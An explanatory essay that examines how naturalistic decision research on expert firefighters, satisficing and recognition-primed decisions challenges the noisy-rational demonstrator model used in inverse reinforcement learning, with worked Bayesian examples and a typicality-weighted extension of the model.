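# What naturalistic decision research implies for inferring goals from expert behavior

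## How goals are inferred from behavior, and what field studies of experts claim

Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods for inferring what people want from what they do. Most of these methods assume that people choose, at least roughly, the best available option. Naturalistic decision research, a branch of psychology, studies how experienced people make decisions at work under time pressure and uncertainty, with real stakes. Its best-known claim is that experts mostly don't compare options. If so, it is unclear how much an observer can learn about experts' goals by watching them.

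*Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988) describes a fire captain who arrived one night in 1985 at a two-and-a-half-story house with flames at the front door and in the upstairs windows. Bystanders told him a woman was trapped upstairs. He went in through the front with three firefighters and called for a hose to go up the burning stairs. In an interview two months later, it came out that he could have sent the hose around the house, broken some windows and hit the fire from the back, which might even have been faster, but that he had never considered doing so.

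Suppose a learner, such as a computer program, sees only the order to go inside and has to infer what the captain values. He seems to put a stranger's life above his crew's safety. He may also care about the house, since spraying water from the back drives a fire further into the building. Or he may have done what fire captains do at house fires, in which case the order is better evidence of his training than of his values.

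### Why infer a reward at all

The learner tries to infer a reward function, a rule that gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the person likes better. The captain is the demonstrator, the person whose behavior the learner observes. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for behavior that earns a lot of reward. Stuart Russell posed the reverse problem in 1998, in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*. Two years later Ng and Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, defined it as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behavior. The assumption that the behavior is optimal is a demonstrator model, which links the person's reward function to their actions. Without some such assumption, the learner can't infer anything in particular from an action.

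The reward usually has several parts. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat the expert as trying to maximize a weighted sum of known features, so the learner only has to find the weights. A decade earlier, before anyone had proposed inverse reinforcement learning, decision researchers had described a fire commander's choice in much the same form in order to reject it. In the opening chapter of *Decision Making in Action* (Klein, Orasanu and colleagues, 1993), a founding collection of the naturalistic field, Judith Orasanu and Terry Connolly imagine a commander who rates each possible action on saving occupants, preserving structures, limiting risk to firefighters, conserving resources and keeping the fire from spreading. The commander weights these ratings, adds them up and takes the action with the best total. Orasanu and Connolly think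 that describing a real fire this way leaves something out, because commanders report doing something else.

A learner can copy an expert's actions directly instead of inferring the reward behind them. This is called behavior cloning, and it works well as long as new situations resemble the old ones. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) points out that a cloned policy is tied to the conditions in which it was learned, whereas a reward can in principle carry over to new ones. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) gives an example in which a cloned policy produces quite meaningless behavior in a new environment. The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, in explaining how a self-driving car might learn from human drivers, quotes Ng and Russell's description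 of the reward function as the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task".

The captain's fire is another example. Klein and colleagues say that attacking from the back would have been reasonable if the house had been empty, if it had not been worth saving, or if an attack from inside would have endangered the buildings next door. A program that copied the captain would learn to take the hose through the front door, even at an empty house. If it instead learned the right weights for the occupants, the house and the neighboring buildings, it could work out each of these exceptions without having seen an example.

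The weights are hard to infer from behavior. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, calls the problem inherently ill-posed because several reward functions can make the same behavior optimal. Observing a captain at one house fire cannot show whether he cares about the trapped woman or the house. Observing him at a second fire, in a building that everybody knows is empty, might. Villin and colleagues build on recent proofs that demonstrations in as few as two sufficiently different environments can remove this kind of ambiguity. Their algorithm chooses which environment to ask the expert about next, and in their experiments it needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the methods they compared it with. Researchers in a robotics lab can change an object's friction to suit such an algorithm, but nobody can adjust house fires in this way.

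Their guarantees also rest on a demonstrator model, which assumes that the expert is optimal apart from a known amount of randomness. If the assumed amount is wrong, or the expert falls short in some other way, the results still hold, but with an extra error proportional to the expert's shortfall. Such a mismatch between the assumed demonstrator model and how the person really decides is called misspecification. If the field studies are right about experts, misspecification is normal when inferring goals from expert behavior, and what matters is how much harm it does.

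### The noisy-rational model

Strict optimality is too brittle to use with people, since a single slip would rule out the true reward function. The usual repair is to let the demonstrator make mistakes, and to make bad mistakes rarer than small ones. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, write this for a person who picks an option c from a set C:

P(c) = exp(β r(c)) / Σ exp(β r(c′)), where the sum runs over every option c′ in C

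P(c) is proportional to exp(β r(c)). This is the noisy-rational model, which many papers call Boltzmann-rational, and it is common in psychology and economics as well as in AI. The choice set C contains the options from which the learner assumes the person chose. The number β is the rationality parameter. At β = 0, every option is equally likely, regardless of reward. As β grows without limit, the probability concentrates on the options with the highest reward, and each observed choice becomes a hard constraint on the reward function, requiring that no other option in the set have a higher reward.

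As an example with invented numbers, say that going inside scores 1 for the occupants and 0 for crew safety, while attacking from the back scores 0 for the occupants and 1 for crew safety. A captain who puts all the weight on the occupants has a reward of 1 for going inside and 0 for attacking from the back, so he goes inside with probability exp(β) / (exp(β) + 1). This probability is about 0.62 when β is 0.5, not much better than a coin toss, and about 0.993 when β is 5. Raising β makes him act on his values more reliably without changing those values.

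To go from the action back to the values, the learner uses Bayes' rule:

P(r | c) ∝ P(c | r) × P(r)

After seeing a choice, the learner multiplies its previous belief in each reward function by the probability of the choice under that function, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose the learner starts out evenly divided between the captain just described and one who puts all the weight on the crew. The second captain would go inside with probability 0.38 if β is 0.5 and 0.007 if β is 5. So after seeing the order to go inside, the learner's belief in the first captain rises from 0.5 to 0.62 if β is 0.5, and to 0.993 if β is 5.

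Each order to go inside multiplies the odds by exp(β), so it takes ten such fires at the low β to move the learner as far as one fire at the high β. β therefore sets how strongly each action counts as evidence. The learner cannot infer β from the captain's choices alone, because only the product of β and the reward appears in the formula. A careless captain with strong preferences will behave the same way as a careful one with mild preferences. The learner must therefore be given either β or the scale of the rewards.

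Inferring a goal from a choice also requires a choice set. The set is known when a researcher asks a person to choose between two options, but when the person is just acting, the learner has to assume one. Jeon and colleagues take it to be every course of action the person could have demonstrated. They acknowledge that because nobody observes the set, the learner may get it wrong and make a worse inference about the reward. The calculation above included the attack from the back because the captain could have ordered it, but by his own account he never thought of it.

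### Choosing what is good enough

Doubts that people choose optimally are much older than inverse reinforcement learning. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Herbert Simon set out to replace the "economic man" of traditional theory, who knows a great deal about his circumstances, has stable preferences, and can calculate which course of action will satisfy them best. Simon found no evidence that people perform such calculations in any complex choice.

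Simon illustrates his alternative with a person selling a house who regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. This price is the seller's aspiration level, and the seller takes the first offer that meets it. Simon considers the objection that a rational seller would prefer $25,000 to $16,000, even if both are satisfactory. One of his replies is that offers often come one at a time, and the seller may have to answer each before hearing the next. The aspiration level also tends to rise when satisfactory options are easy to find and fall when they are scarce. In an appendix, Simon works out the best minimum price to set each day for a seller who knows the odds of every future offer. He thinks an ordinary seller starts high and adjusts as offers come in, without ever calculating a probability.

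In his 1956 sequel to the 1955 paper, about the environments in which people and animals choose, Simon named the behavior. He wrote that organisms adapt well enough to "satisfice" but in general do not "optimize". Satisficing has come to mean taking an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best one.

A satisficer's choice is also evidence, but only about the threshold for accepting an option. The seller who takes $16,000 on Monday had a minimum price of $16,000 or less, but the sale doesn't show how the seller would have valued $25,000 on Friday. A noisy-rational learner that included Friday's offer in the choice set would have to infer that the seller made a mistake or didn't care much about money.

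Simon's model separates all the alternatives open to a person from the smaller set the person considers, a distinction this learner misses. When nothing in the smaller set will do, the person may widen it. The market decides the order in which a house seller meets options, but a chess player usually plays the first forced mate that comes to mind, and Simon admitted that there was no theory to predict which one that would be. Thirty years later, Klein and colleagues raised a related objection, that Simon had not explained how people can count on finding a workable option without generating them all. They proposed that experience makes this possible.

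### Why decision research left the laboratory

Simon had relied on what he called casual empiricism, whereas naturalistic decision researchers studied people in the field. The US Army Research Institute started a program in 1985 to make decision research more useful to those who had to apply it, and it paid for the firefighter interviews, which ran from April to October of that year. The Navy took an interest after the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, when its crew mistook the plane for an attacker. In September 1989, more than thirty researchers who had been studying jurors, nurses, pilots, nuclear plant operators and others met in Dayton, Ohio, and researchers usually date the field from that meeting. One of them, Raanan Lipshitz, counted nine models of decision making that had been developed in parallel. Klein (2008) recalls in *Naturalistic Decision Making*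 that the groups had reached similar conclusions independently.

They had two complaints about earlier work. The practical one was that it hadn't helped. Klein writes that by the late 1980s, experiments had made it fairly clear that people did not decide by listing options, scoring them all on the same dimensions and multiplying probabilities by utilities. But training courses and decision aids still followed those formal standards, and they neither improved decisions nor caught on with their intended users.

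The other complaint, about method, was that laboratory studies mostly used novices who had plenty of time and nothing at stake. At a fire, people with decades of practice decide in seconds, and lives depend on their decisions. Orasanu and Connolly give reasons to think that such differences can change the result. In one study, judges and parole officers recommended different sentences in a laboratory simulation than in the courtroom, because the simulation left out things that mattered in court. They also cite a sparrow whose song varies with the stages of breeding. Laboratory work had missed this variation because the bird does not breed in laboratories.

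This is a fair argument for going into the field, but it doesn't show that the findings are correct. An interviewer gives up control over the conditions and has to trust the expert's memory. Klein and colleagues defined a decision point as a moment when the commander could have taken more than one course of action, whether or not he noticed, and the interviewers sometimes had to suggest the other courses themselves. So they too were building a choice set from outside, much as a noisy-rational learner does. Unlike the learner, they then asked the commander whether he had ever seen the moment as a choice, and at over 80 percent of the decision points his answer suggested that he had relied on recognition. These answers led to the recognition-primed decision model, in which an expert matches a situation to a familiar type and takes the first action that seems workable.

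Orasanu and Connolly list shifting, conflicting or poorly defined goals among the features of natural settings. Their example is a fire that started in the laundry chute of an apartment building. The commander first sent crews to put it out from above. When he saw smoke pouring from the eaves, he told them to stop fighting the fire and search for people room by room. A single reward function with fixed weights could explain this switch. A commander who always put lives far above property would do the same once he realized that the fire was out of control and the people upstairs were in danger. Inferring goals would be harder if commanders decided how much one thing matters against another only when a fire forced them to, because there might then be no fixed weights to recover. Orasanu and Connolly do think that such trade-offs are often new to the person facing them and need a quick answer.

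### Four views of what follows

Few works bring these two literatures together. Allred, Richardson and colleagues (2025) come close in *Decision-Making Amid Information-Based Threats in Sociotechnical Systems*. They review naturalistic decision research and argue that building AI systems that reflect human values requires a unified understanding of how people actually decide, but their main subject is misinformation and similar threats. Klein's list of what the naturalistic field had contributed by 2008 covers research methods, army doctrine, planning and training. In research on goal inference, Villin and colleagues (2026) still start from the assumption that the expert is optimal. Readers therefore have to piece together positions on what expert recognition means for goal inference partly from works on other subjects.

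The most pessimistic of the four main views is that recognition undermines goal inference, because an expert who never weighed the alternatives has not revealed a preference among them. A defender of current methods can reply that the noisy-rational model already covers satisficing, since Jeon and colleagues derive the formula from an agent whose choices are, on average, within a set distance of the best. Others would change the demonstrator model to match how people decide, and then infer goals through that model. Some would say that observation alone is never enough, and that somebody also has to ask the experts, as the interviewers did with the captain.

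## The view that recognition undermines goal inference

On the pessimistic view, a learner that treats the captain's order as evidence that he preferred going inside may infer a preference he does not have. The psychology behind this view comes from Klein's recognition-primed decision model, and the logic comes mostly from work on inverse reinforcement learning that does not discuss firefighters.

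### From recognition to action

In the model, an expert starts by recognizing a situation as a familiar type, usually without matching it to one remembered case. ShadowBox Training's *A Primer on Recognition Primed Decision-Making (RPD)* (2025), from Klein's training company, compares this to using a toaster, which people do without recalling a particular slice of toast. Klein and colleagues asked fire commanders whether earlier incidents had guided their decisions at 156 decision points, and found only three that had. In one of the three, a billboard near the roof of a burning apartment building reminded the commander of another billboard that had fallen, and he moved the crowd back.

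Klein and colleagues wrote in 1993 that recognizing the type of situation brings four things with it: cues to watch, expectations about what will happen next, plausible goals, and a typical action. The commander at the laundry-chute fire had seen no smoke from outside, so he thought the fire had just started. He needed to find out how far up the chute it had spread (a cue), believed his crews could get above it in time (an expectation), aimed to put it out (a goal), and sent hoses to the first and second floors (the action). But the fire had already passed the second floor. When he saw smoke under the eaves, all four changed together, and the front stairway, which had not mattered until then, became the residents' main way out.

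Inverse reinforcement learning treats a person as bringing a reward function to a situation and acting on it. In Klein's model, the situation supplies some of the goals as well as the action. Klein writes that the goals at the laundry-chute fire depended partly on doctrine, such as rules about when to search a building, and partly on the details of that fire. A learner that inferred those goals from the commander's orders might be learning his fire department's goals.

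Experts can notice a wrong match when their expectations fail. One firefighter in the 1988 study led his men into a burning house and sprayed what looked like the source of the fire, at the rear. The water did less than he expected, and the house was getting very hot and very quiet. He had no idea what was going on, but he ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The source of the fire had been in the basement. He attributed his order to a "sixth sense", while Klein and colleagues think he had noticed that the heat, the sound and the effect of the water did not fit together as they usually do. He had not judged the floor unsafe, though an observer would naturally suppose that he had, and that he had decided the house was not worth the risk.

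Once a typical action comes to mind, an expert who has time imagines carrying it out. If the action works as imagined, the expert goes ahead. If problems appear, the expert tries to fix them, and if that fails, rejects the action and considers the next most typical one. An expert without time does the first action that comes to mind.

In a rescue from the same study, the commander went through most of these steps in under a minute. A semi-conscious woman was dangling from the supports of a sign on a highway overpass, with two firefighters holding her arms and legs. The commander first thought of the standard rescue harness, but it straps on from the front and she was face down. He imagined turning her over and saw that this would endanger her and his crew. The next standard device, a strap, had the same drawback. He tried to think of another way to attach the strap, but found none simple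 enough to talk his crew through. Then he remembered that the belts firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders buckle easily from behind, and he sent for one.

Ladder belts are sized for sturdy firefighters in thick coats, and the woman slipped out of hers. Another crew on a ladder below caught her. Afterwards the commander realized that he could have tied a rope to her wrists. Fire crews no longer thought of rope as a main rescue tool, and he had not thought of it during the rescue.

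### How this differs from maximizing

A maximizer scores every option and takes the highest-scoring one. The commander on the overpass considered options one at a time, without comparing them, and took the first that seemed good enough. He started with the most typical option and stopped before reaching the rope, so he could not have chosen it, however good it was. If the ladder belt had been standard equipment for such rescues, he would presumably have used it without considering the harness. His choice therefore depended on the order of the options as well as on what he valued.

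The noisy-rational model also allows for poor choices, but it makes their likelihood depend on the values of the options. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that an agent would have to estimate the rewards perfectly to follow the model exactly. But the commander's failure to think of the rope had nothing to do with how well it would have worked.

Values do affect how the expert tests an option. In *Naturalistic Decision Making and Wildland Firefighting*, a talk to wildland firefighters, Klein (1995) described commanders as picking the first option that is possible and involves minimal risk. Somebody who cared less about risk would accept more options. But the test is a threshold, and not a very precise one. Klein (2008) describes commanders working through less and less typical actions until one feels comfortable. An observer usually sees only the action that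 passed, because the commander rejects the others in his head, as he did the harness.

All of this relies on the commanders' own accounts of how they decided. In 1993 Klein conceded that they might have been comparing options unconsciously, but said that the burden of proof lies with anyone who claims they were. That may be a fair rule for a dispute between psychologists, but it is less useful to someone building a learner, because the noisy-rational model could be roughly right about commanders if they do compare options without knowing it.

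### An expert who always picks the second-best option

An invented example shows how badly the wrong assumption can distort inferences about goals. Suppose an expert repeatedly faces the same situation and can take action A, B or C, whose true values to the expert are 7, 9 and 4. The expert's aspiration level is 6, so A and B are both acceptable. A is the most typical action and comes to mind first. Because it is acceptable, the expert stops searching and picks A every time.

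Now let a noisy-rational learner with β = 1 watch. It assumes that the expert chose from all three actions, and it is weighing the true rewards against a false version that swaps A and B:

P(A | true rewards: A 7, B 9, C 4) = e⁷ / (e⁷ + e⁹ + e⁴) ≈ 0.12

P(A | false rewards: A 9, B 7, C 4) = e⁹ / (e⁹ + e⁷ + e⁴) ≈ 0.88

The two denominators are the same, so each choice of A favors the false rewards by a factor of e², or about 7.4. Ten choices favor them by e²⁰, or about 485 million. A learner that started out a million to one in favor of the true rewards would end up nearly 500 to one against them, and every further observation would make this worse.

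Lowering β only slows the process. At β = 0.1, the learner needs a hundred choices to reach the error it previously reached in ten. Letting the learner fit β to the choices doesn't help much either. Under the true rewards, no value of β makes A more than about 34 percent likely, whereas under the false ones A becomes almost certain as β grows. To the learner, then, an expert who picks A every time looks like a very reliable maximizer with a strong preference for A.

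A learner that knew the process would conclude only that A is worth at least 6, which is true. Every reward function that meets this condition predicts the same behavior, so the swapped rewards and the true ones remain as plausible as they were at the start. B could be worth 9, 900, or nothing. This learner would get no more information from ten choices than from one.

The example is a deliberately hard case for the noisy-rational learner, because the first action that comes to the expert's mind is worse than one the expert didn't consider. If the first action to come to mind were nearly always the best, the learner would get the top of the ranking right by luck. The learner would still be wrong to infer anything about B and C from the fact that the expert didn't take them.

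Typicality can also become part of an inferred reward without worsening its fit to the choices. In *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, Xing (2026) studies people who compare two AI-written answers. Xing assumes that the odds of choosing an answer depend on the true difference in value, scaled by the person's attention, plus a default pull toward one answer. If attention is constant and the pull is a steady preference for familiar formats, a standard learner will fit the choices perfectly by adding that preference to the reward. It will then misrank any pair in which the preference outweighs the difference in value that the person noticed. Xing proves that choice probabilities alone do not, in general, separate value, attention and default. Experts have a similar but stronger pull toward typical actions, because they may never consider the alternatives.

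### Many goals, one set of actions

A second expert, for whom A really is worth 9 and B 7, might also think of A first and take it every time. The two experts would then leave identical records. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves that no method can tell such a pair apart from their records. Any method must name A as the best action with the same probability for both experts, and likewise for B. Its chances of being right about each expert therefore add up to at most 1, so for at least one of them its chance is no better than half. More records of the same kind do not help. It might help to ask the experts, intervene in the situation, or have good reason to rule one of them out.

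*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) generalizes the argument. It models a person as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns R into behavior and contains all the person's skill, habits and biases. A learner sees only the behavior, p(R), and wants to recover R. Without assumptions about the planner, the learner cannot do this, because for any reward function there is a planner that ignores it and produces the observed behavior anyway.

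Three descriptions fit the captain's behavior perfectly. He may want nothing and act entirely on routine. He may have a peculiar reward function that gives him a point each time he does exactly what he does, and maximize it flawlessly. Or he may want the opposite of what his actions achieve and fail at every step. The first description is a caricature of the recognition-primed expert, but it illustrates the pessimist's worry.

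Armstrong and Mindermann find that preferring simple explanations, the usual way to get rid of silly ones, does not help when simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce the explanation. The program for each of the three silly explanations is barely longer than the program for the behavior itself, which is about as short as any explanation could be. They conjecture that a sensible explanation has to be longer, arguing that it must specify a great deal about human error. For instance, irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for things, and a full account would have to explain why this effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. They do prove that, in any reasonable programming language, reversing both the planner and the reward adds almost nothing to the length, so a preference for simplicity cannot even be used to distinguish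 a reward function from its opposite.

Their example is a poker hand. Alice holds a strong hand, Bob is playing with great confidence, and she calls. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that his hand is probably weaker. Or she may be attracted to Bob, hope to flatter him by letting him win big, and have worked out from his manner that his hand is probably stronger. The two goals are opposites in this hand, but they lead to the same call because they come with different ways of reading the situation.

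This problem is worse than the ambiguity that Villin and colleagues can remove with a second environment. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers the milder ambiguity, in which the learner knows the decision rule. The learner can still take the logarithm of how often a person chooses each action, call that the reward, and fit the behavior perfectly while getting the reward wrong. Experiments can expose this error by changing the environment, if the person then does something the false reward did not predict. But Armstrong and Mindermann's result holds even if the learner already knows what the person would do in every situation.

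In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, AI researcher Paul Christiano makes the same generous assumption, giving a learner unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any series of observations. The learner must then produce any reasonable account of what the person wants. Christiano calls this the easy version of the goal inference problem and considers it wide open. The problem matters most for a system that is supposed to do better than the expert. A perfect copy of the commander on the overpass would send for the ladder belt. To bring a rope instead, a system would need a way to tell that the belt was an error and not a preference, and the table doesn't distinguish the two. Christiano therefore calls modeling the expert's mistakes "the main affair".

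Christiano grants that goal inference works in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, where people are roughly rational and a simple model of their errors is roughly right. He doubts that it would work for designing a city. Commanding a crew at a fire probably falls between the two.

Steinhardt and Evans (2017) show that a learner can go wrong even when it is much less ignorant than this. If it wrongly believes that a person could have taken some action, it may conclude that they strongly wanted to avoid it. (The commander could physically have tied on a rope, but the action was otherwise unavailable to him.) They also simulate Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task and leaves it until the last day. After six days, a learner that assumes she acts optimally apart from random slips is very confident that she doesn't care about the task, while a learner that allows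 for procrastination never becomes confident of that.

Checking a learner's predictions may not reveal the error. If someone spends 99 days on boring work to reach a goal on day 100, a learner that infers they enjoy boring work will predict their behavior correctly on 99 percent of the days. In the three-option example, the predictions of a noisy-rational learner that also fits β approach perfect accuracy as it assigns more probability to a false ranking.

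### How people manage anyway

In its strongest form, this argument seems to rule out too much, because people regularly infer what others want from their behavior and are often right. Anyone who watched the captain run into a burning house after hearing that a woman was trapped upstairs would say he was trying to save her.

Armstrong and Mindermann raise this objection themselves. They say their theorem applies to people as much as to machines, so people must bring something to the task that they did not get from observation. They call these additions normative assumptions, meaning shared beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly sensible behavior. For example, nobody seriously thinks that the captain wants the woman to die and is incompetent. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of Bob, a smoker who would keep smoking even if an effective cure for the habit existed.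 The theory that Bob values smoking predicts his behavior very well, but people who know something about addiction may still reject it.

Some evidence suggests that people assume others sometimes act without planning. In *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind*, Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2016) showed 264 adults a map on which someone repeatedly took the shortest route between work and home. Then a new shortcut opened. Of the participants who had seen two trips, 94 percent predicted that the person would take the shortcut, compared with 86 percent of those who had seen eight. The experimenters then told participants that the person had kept to the old route and asked them why. Participants mentioned habit or routine in 43 percent of explanations after two trips and 57 percent after eight.

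So people start by assuming that others plan sensibly, and relax the assumption a little when they see repetition. They probably don't relax it enough. Gershman and colleagues cite research on virtual mazes in which, after nine repetitions, most people missed half of the shortcuts that opened up. They also acknowledge that seeing eight trips may have made observers surer that the person liked the old route. If so, the observers were confusing habit with preference, as the pessimist says goal inference does.

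Researchers can build assumptions of this sort into a machine. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues model people as planners who look only a limited way ahead and replan as they go. Their system can infer goals from failed actions as well as successful ones. The theorem does not rule this out, because it concerns inference from behavior alone, but it does mean that the system's builders must get their assumptions from somewhere other than the behavior.

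Everyday assumptions may not be enough to infer an expert's goals. They work well for coarse goals, like saving a woman from a fire, which the captain shares with everybody watching. They are much less useful for inferring how much risk to a crew he would accept to save a building, or why he does things in a particular way. In his 1995 talk, Klein recalled asking a firefighter why he had gone into a burning house, when Klein would have been tempted to work from outside. The firefighter was trying not to drive the fire deeper into the house, but an outsider might have thought he liked danger.

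The same firefighter's case is also a reason not to accept the pessimistic view in full. He never thought he had a second option, yet he had taken account of the kind of fire, how the house was built and how far away the other buildings were. Someone who watched him at enough different fires could find out which of these factors lead him to go inside and which keep him out. That would be evidence of what he, or whoever trained him, is trying to protect, even if he has never compared going inside with staying out.

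## The view that the noisy-rational model already covers satisficing

Defenders of current methods can reply that the noisy-rational model already lets people settle for less than the best. Jeon and colleagues derive the noisy-rational model from Simon's satisficer and conclude that the two ideas "are in fact equivalent".

### From a satisficer to the formula

Jeon and colleagues begin their derivation by replacing Simon's threshold, such as the house seller's minimum price, with an average. They describe satisficers by their average reward, which is the best available reward minus a shortfall, ε. Someone with ε = 0 always picks the best option, and someone with a larger ε settles for less.

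The shortfall alone doesn't determine how often the person picks each option. If ε is 2 for the expert who can choose A, B or C, worth 7, 9 and 4, the average reward is 7. The expert could get this average by always picking A, by picking B 60 percent of the time and C 40 percent, or by using any of infinitely many mixtures of all three.

To settle on one of these, Jeon and colleagues use the principle of maximum entropy, which they take from the physicist Edwin Jaynes. Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is:

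H(P) = −Σ P(c) log P(c)

It is zero when one option is certain and highest when all options are equally likely. The principle tells a modeler to use the most spread-out probabilities that fit the known facts, since anything more concentrated would claim knowledge that the modeler doesn't have. Here the only known fact is the average reward, so the task is to maximize H(P) subject to two constraints:

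Σ P(c) r(c) = max r − ε, and Σ P(c) = 1

The standard method attaches a multiplier to each constraint, β to the first and μ to the second, and sets the derivative for each option to zero:

−log P(c) − 1 + β r(c) + μ = 0

So log P(c) equals β r(c) plus a constant that is the same for all options. P(c) is therefore proportional to exp(β r(c)), which is the noisy-rational model.

The shortfall determines β. Raising β moves probability toward better options and raises the average reward, so a larger ε always goes with a smaller β. In the example, a shortfall of about 0.27 gives β = 1, and a shortfall of 2 gives β ≈ 0.08. Picking at random gives an average shortfall of 2.33 and corresponds to β = 0.

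The derivation doesn't depend on how the person searches for options or decides to stop. Jeon and colleagues count this as a merit, because it lets them model a satisficer "without implicitly adding in any other assumptions". The randomness represents the modeler's ignorance, so a defender of the model doesn't have to believe that fire captains choose at random.

### Predicting choices without copying thought

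The pessimist objects that the commanders never compared their options. A defender of the noisy-rational model can answer that a learner needs to predict what people with given goals will choose, and that a model can do this without reproducing their thoughts. On this view, people choose as if they were noisily maximizing.

*Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) contains an argument of this kind. An agent tries to maximize its utility, runs out of resources at a moment it cannot foresee, and has to act on whatever plan it has by then. To an observer, the agent seems to have deliberately weighed utility against the resources further thought would use, although it did not. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, explain that the agent is better off not attempting this weighing, because finding the best use of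 limited thinking time is a harder problem than the original decision, and solving that problem efficiently would raise an even harder one.

Their illustration is an urn of numbered balls, from which someone draws a certain number and keeps the highest. The result looks random to an observer, and it improves with the number of draws, which acts much like β. This is a sensible model of limited effort, but the person drawing compares each new ball with the best so far, and commanders say they don't compare options in this way.

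A theorem also supports the "as if" defense. *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues, 2017) compares two kinds of economic model. In one, people know what each option is worth to them, but their choices look random to researchers who can't observe everything that matters to them. In the other, people are unsure what the options are worth, and finding out takes effort. For a broad class of assumptions about that effort, every model of one kind has a counterpart of the other kind with the same choice probabilities. Researchers therefore can't tell from choices alone which process produced them, and they don't need to if they only want the probabilities.

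*Human irrationality* (2021) gives evidence that a learner can infer more about rewards from noisy-rational choices than from perfectly rational ones. A noisy chooser picks the worse option less often as the gap in reward widens, so the learner can estimate the gap from how often each option is chosen. This isn't possible with a perfect maximizer, which always picks the better option, however small the gap.

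All of this depends on the model predicting choices well, and it doesn't for the expert who always picks A. That expert's shortfall is 2, so β is about 0.08, and the model predicts A 34 percent of the time, B 40 percent and C 26 percent. This matches the expert's average reward but makes B the most common action. Only false rewards predict this expert well, so judging rewards by how well they predict choices, as the model's defenders do, favors a false reward.

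The claimed equivalence therefore holds in only one direction. Every satisficer has some average shortfall, but the derivation gives all satisficers with the same average shortfall the same choice probabilities, even though they can behave very differently.

### Adding the order in which options come to mind

A defender of the model has a good answer to this. Under maximum entropy, a modeler should use everything they know, and should spread the probabilities widely only when they know nothing beyond the average. The field studies also show that experts think of options in order of typicality, and the defender can add that fact to the model.

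The original derivation already depended on how the options were listed, because maximizing entropy over a list treats every item alike. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, gives the example of a language model choosing among eleven equally good answers, ten of which are paraphrases of one another. The noisy-rational formula gives the paraphrases a combined probability of about 91 percent. Similarly, a learner that listed ten slightly different ways to take a hose through the front door and one way to attack from the back would predict that the captain will go in through the front, just because the list has more entries for it. *LESS is More* (2020) proposes a model that corrects for similar options, and reports that the model reduces such errors when robots infer what people want.

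*Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes the noisy-rational model as the best policy for an agent that "starts out indifferent to its actions" and can do only a limited amount of investigation. A fire captain who has just recognized a house fire is not indifferent to the possible actions.

What follows is an original extension, which neither Jeon and colleagues nor the field researchers propose. Give each option a typicality weight q(c), which measures how readily it comes to the expert's mind in that type of situation, and let the weights sum to 1. Then keep the constraint on average reward, but look for the probabilities closest to q instead of the most even ones. The usual measure of closeness is relative entropy:

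D(P‖q) = Σ P(c) log (P(c) / q(c))

Minimizing this leads to the same equation as before with log q(c) added, and so to

P(c) = q(c) exp(β r(c)) / Σ q(c′) exp(β r(c′))

With equal weights, this is the noisy-rational model. With β = 0, the expert acts on typicality alone. Giving an option a weight of zero is equivalent to leaving it out of the choice set. The rope on the highway overpass would have a weight of zero, so the learner could infer nothing about how the commander valued it from his choice of the ladder belt.

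The formula is well known, and only the reading of q as typicality is new. Ortega and Braun derive it from the effort of thinking. In their model, a decision starts from the agent's prior behavior and shifts it toward more useful actions, with a penalty proportional to the relative entropy between the new behavior and the prior. They point out that models with equal starting probabilities are a special case. *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Snoswell, Singh and Ye, 2020) shows that two established methods solve the same problem with different starting distributions. One starts from a baseline policy that the researcher supplies. The other, which is much better known, amounts to using a uniform baseline when all the demonstrations are equally long. A researcher who had typicality weights could therefore use them instead of the uniform baseline, without a new algorithm.

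Now give A a weight of 0.90 and B and C weights of 0.05 each, keep β at 1, and let the learner weigh the true rewards against the version that swaps A and B:

P(A | true rewards) = 0.90 e⁷ / (0.90 e⁷ + 0.05 e⁹ + 0.05 e⁴) ≈ 0.71

P(A | false rewards) = 0.90 e⁹ / (0.90 e⁹ + 0.05 e⁷ + 0.05 e⁴) ≈ 0.99

Each choice of A now favors the false rewards by a factor of about 1.4, down from 7.4. Ten choices together favor them by a factor of about 29, down from 485 million. A learner that initially favored the true rewards by a million to one would still favor them by about 34,000 to one.

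The weights also make unusual choices stronger evidence. A single choice of B would favor the true rewards by a factor of about 39, more than enough to cancel ten choices of A. With equal weights the factor would be only 7.4. Giving unusual choices more weight seems right, since a commander who passes over the standard action probably has a reason.

But the expert in the example never takes B, and the learner still moves toward the false rewards. After about 60 choices of A, the false rewards lead by as much as they did after ten choices with equal weights. A weight of 0.99 on A would reduce the factor for ten choices to about 1.4, and the error disappears only if A is the only option that can come to mind.

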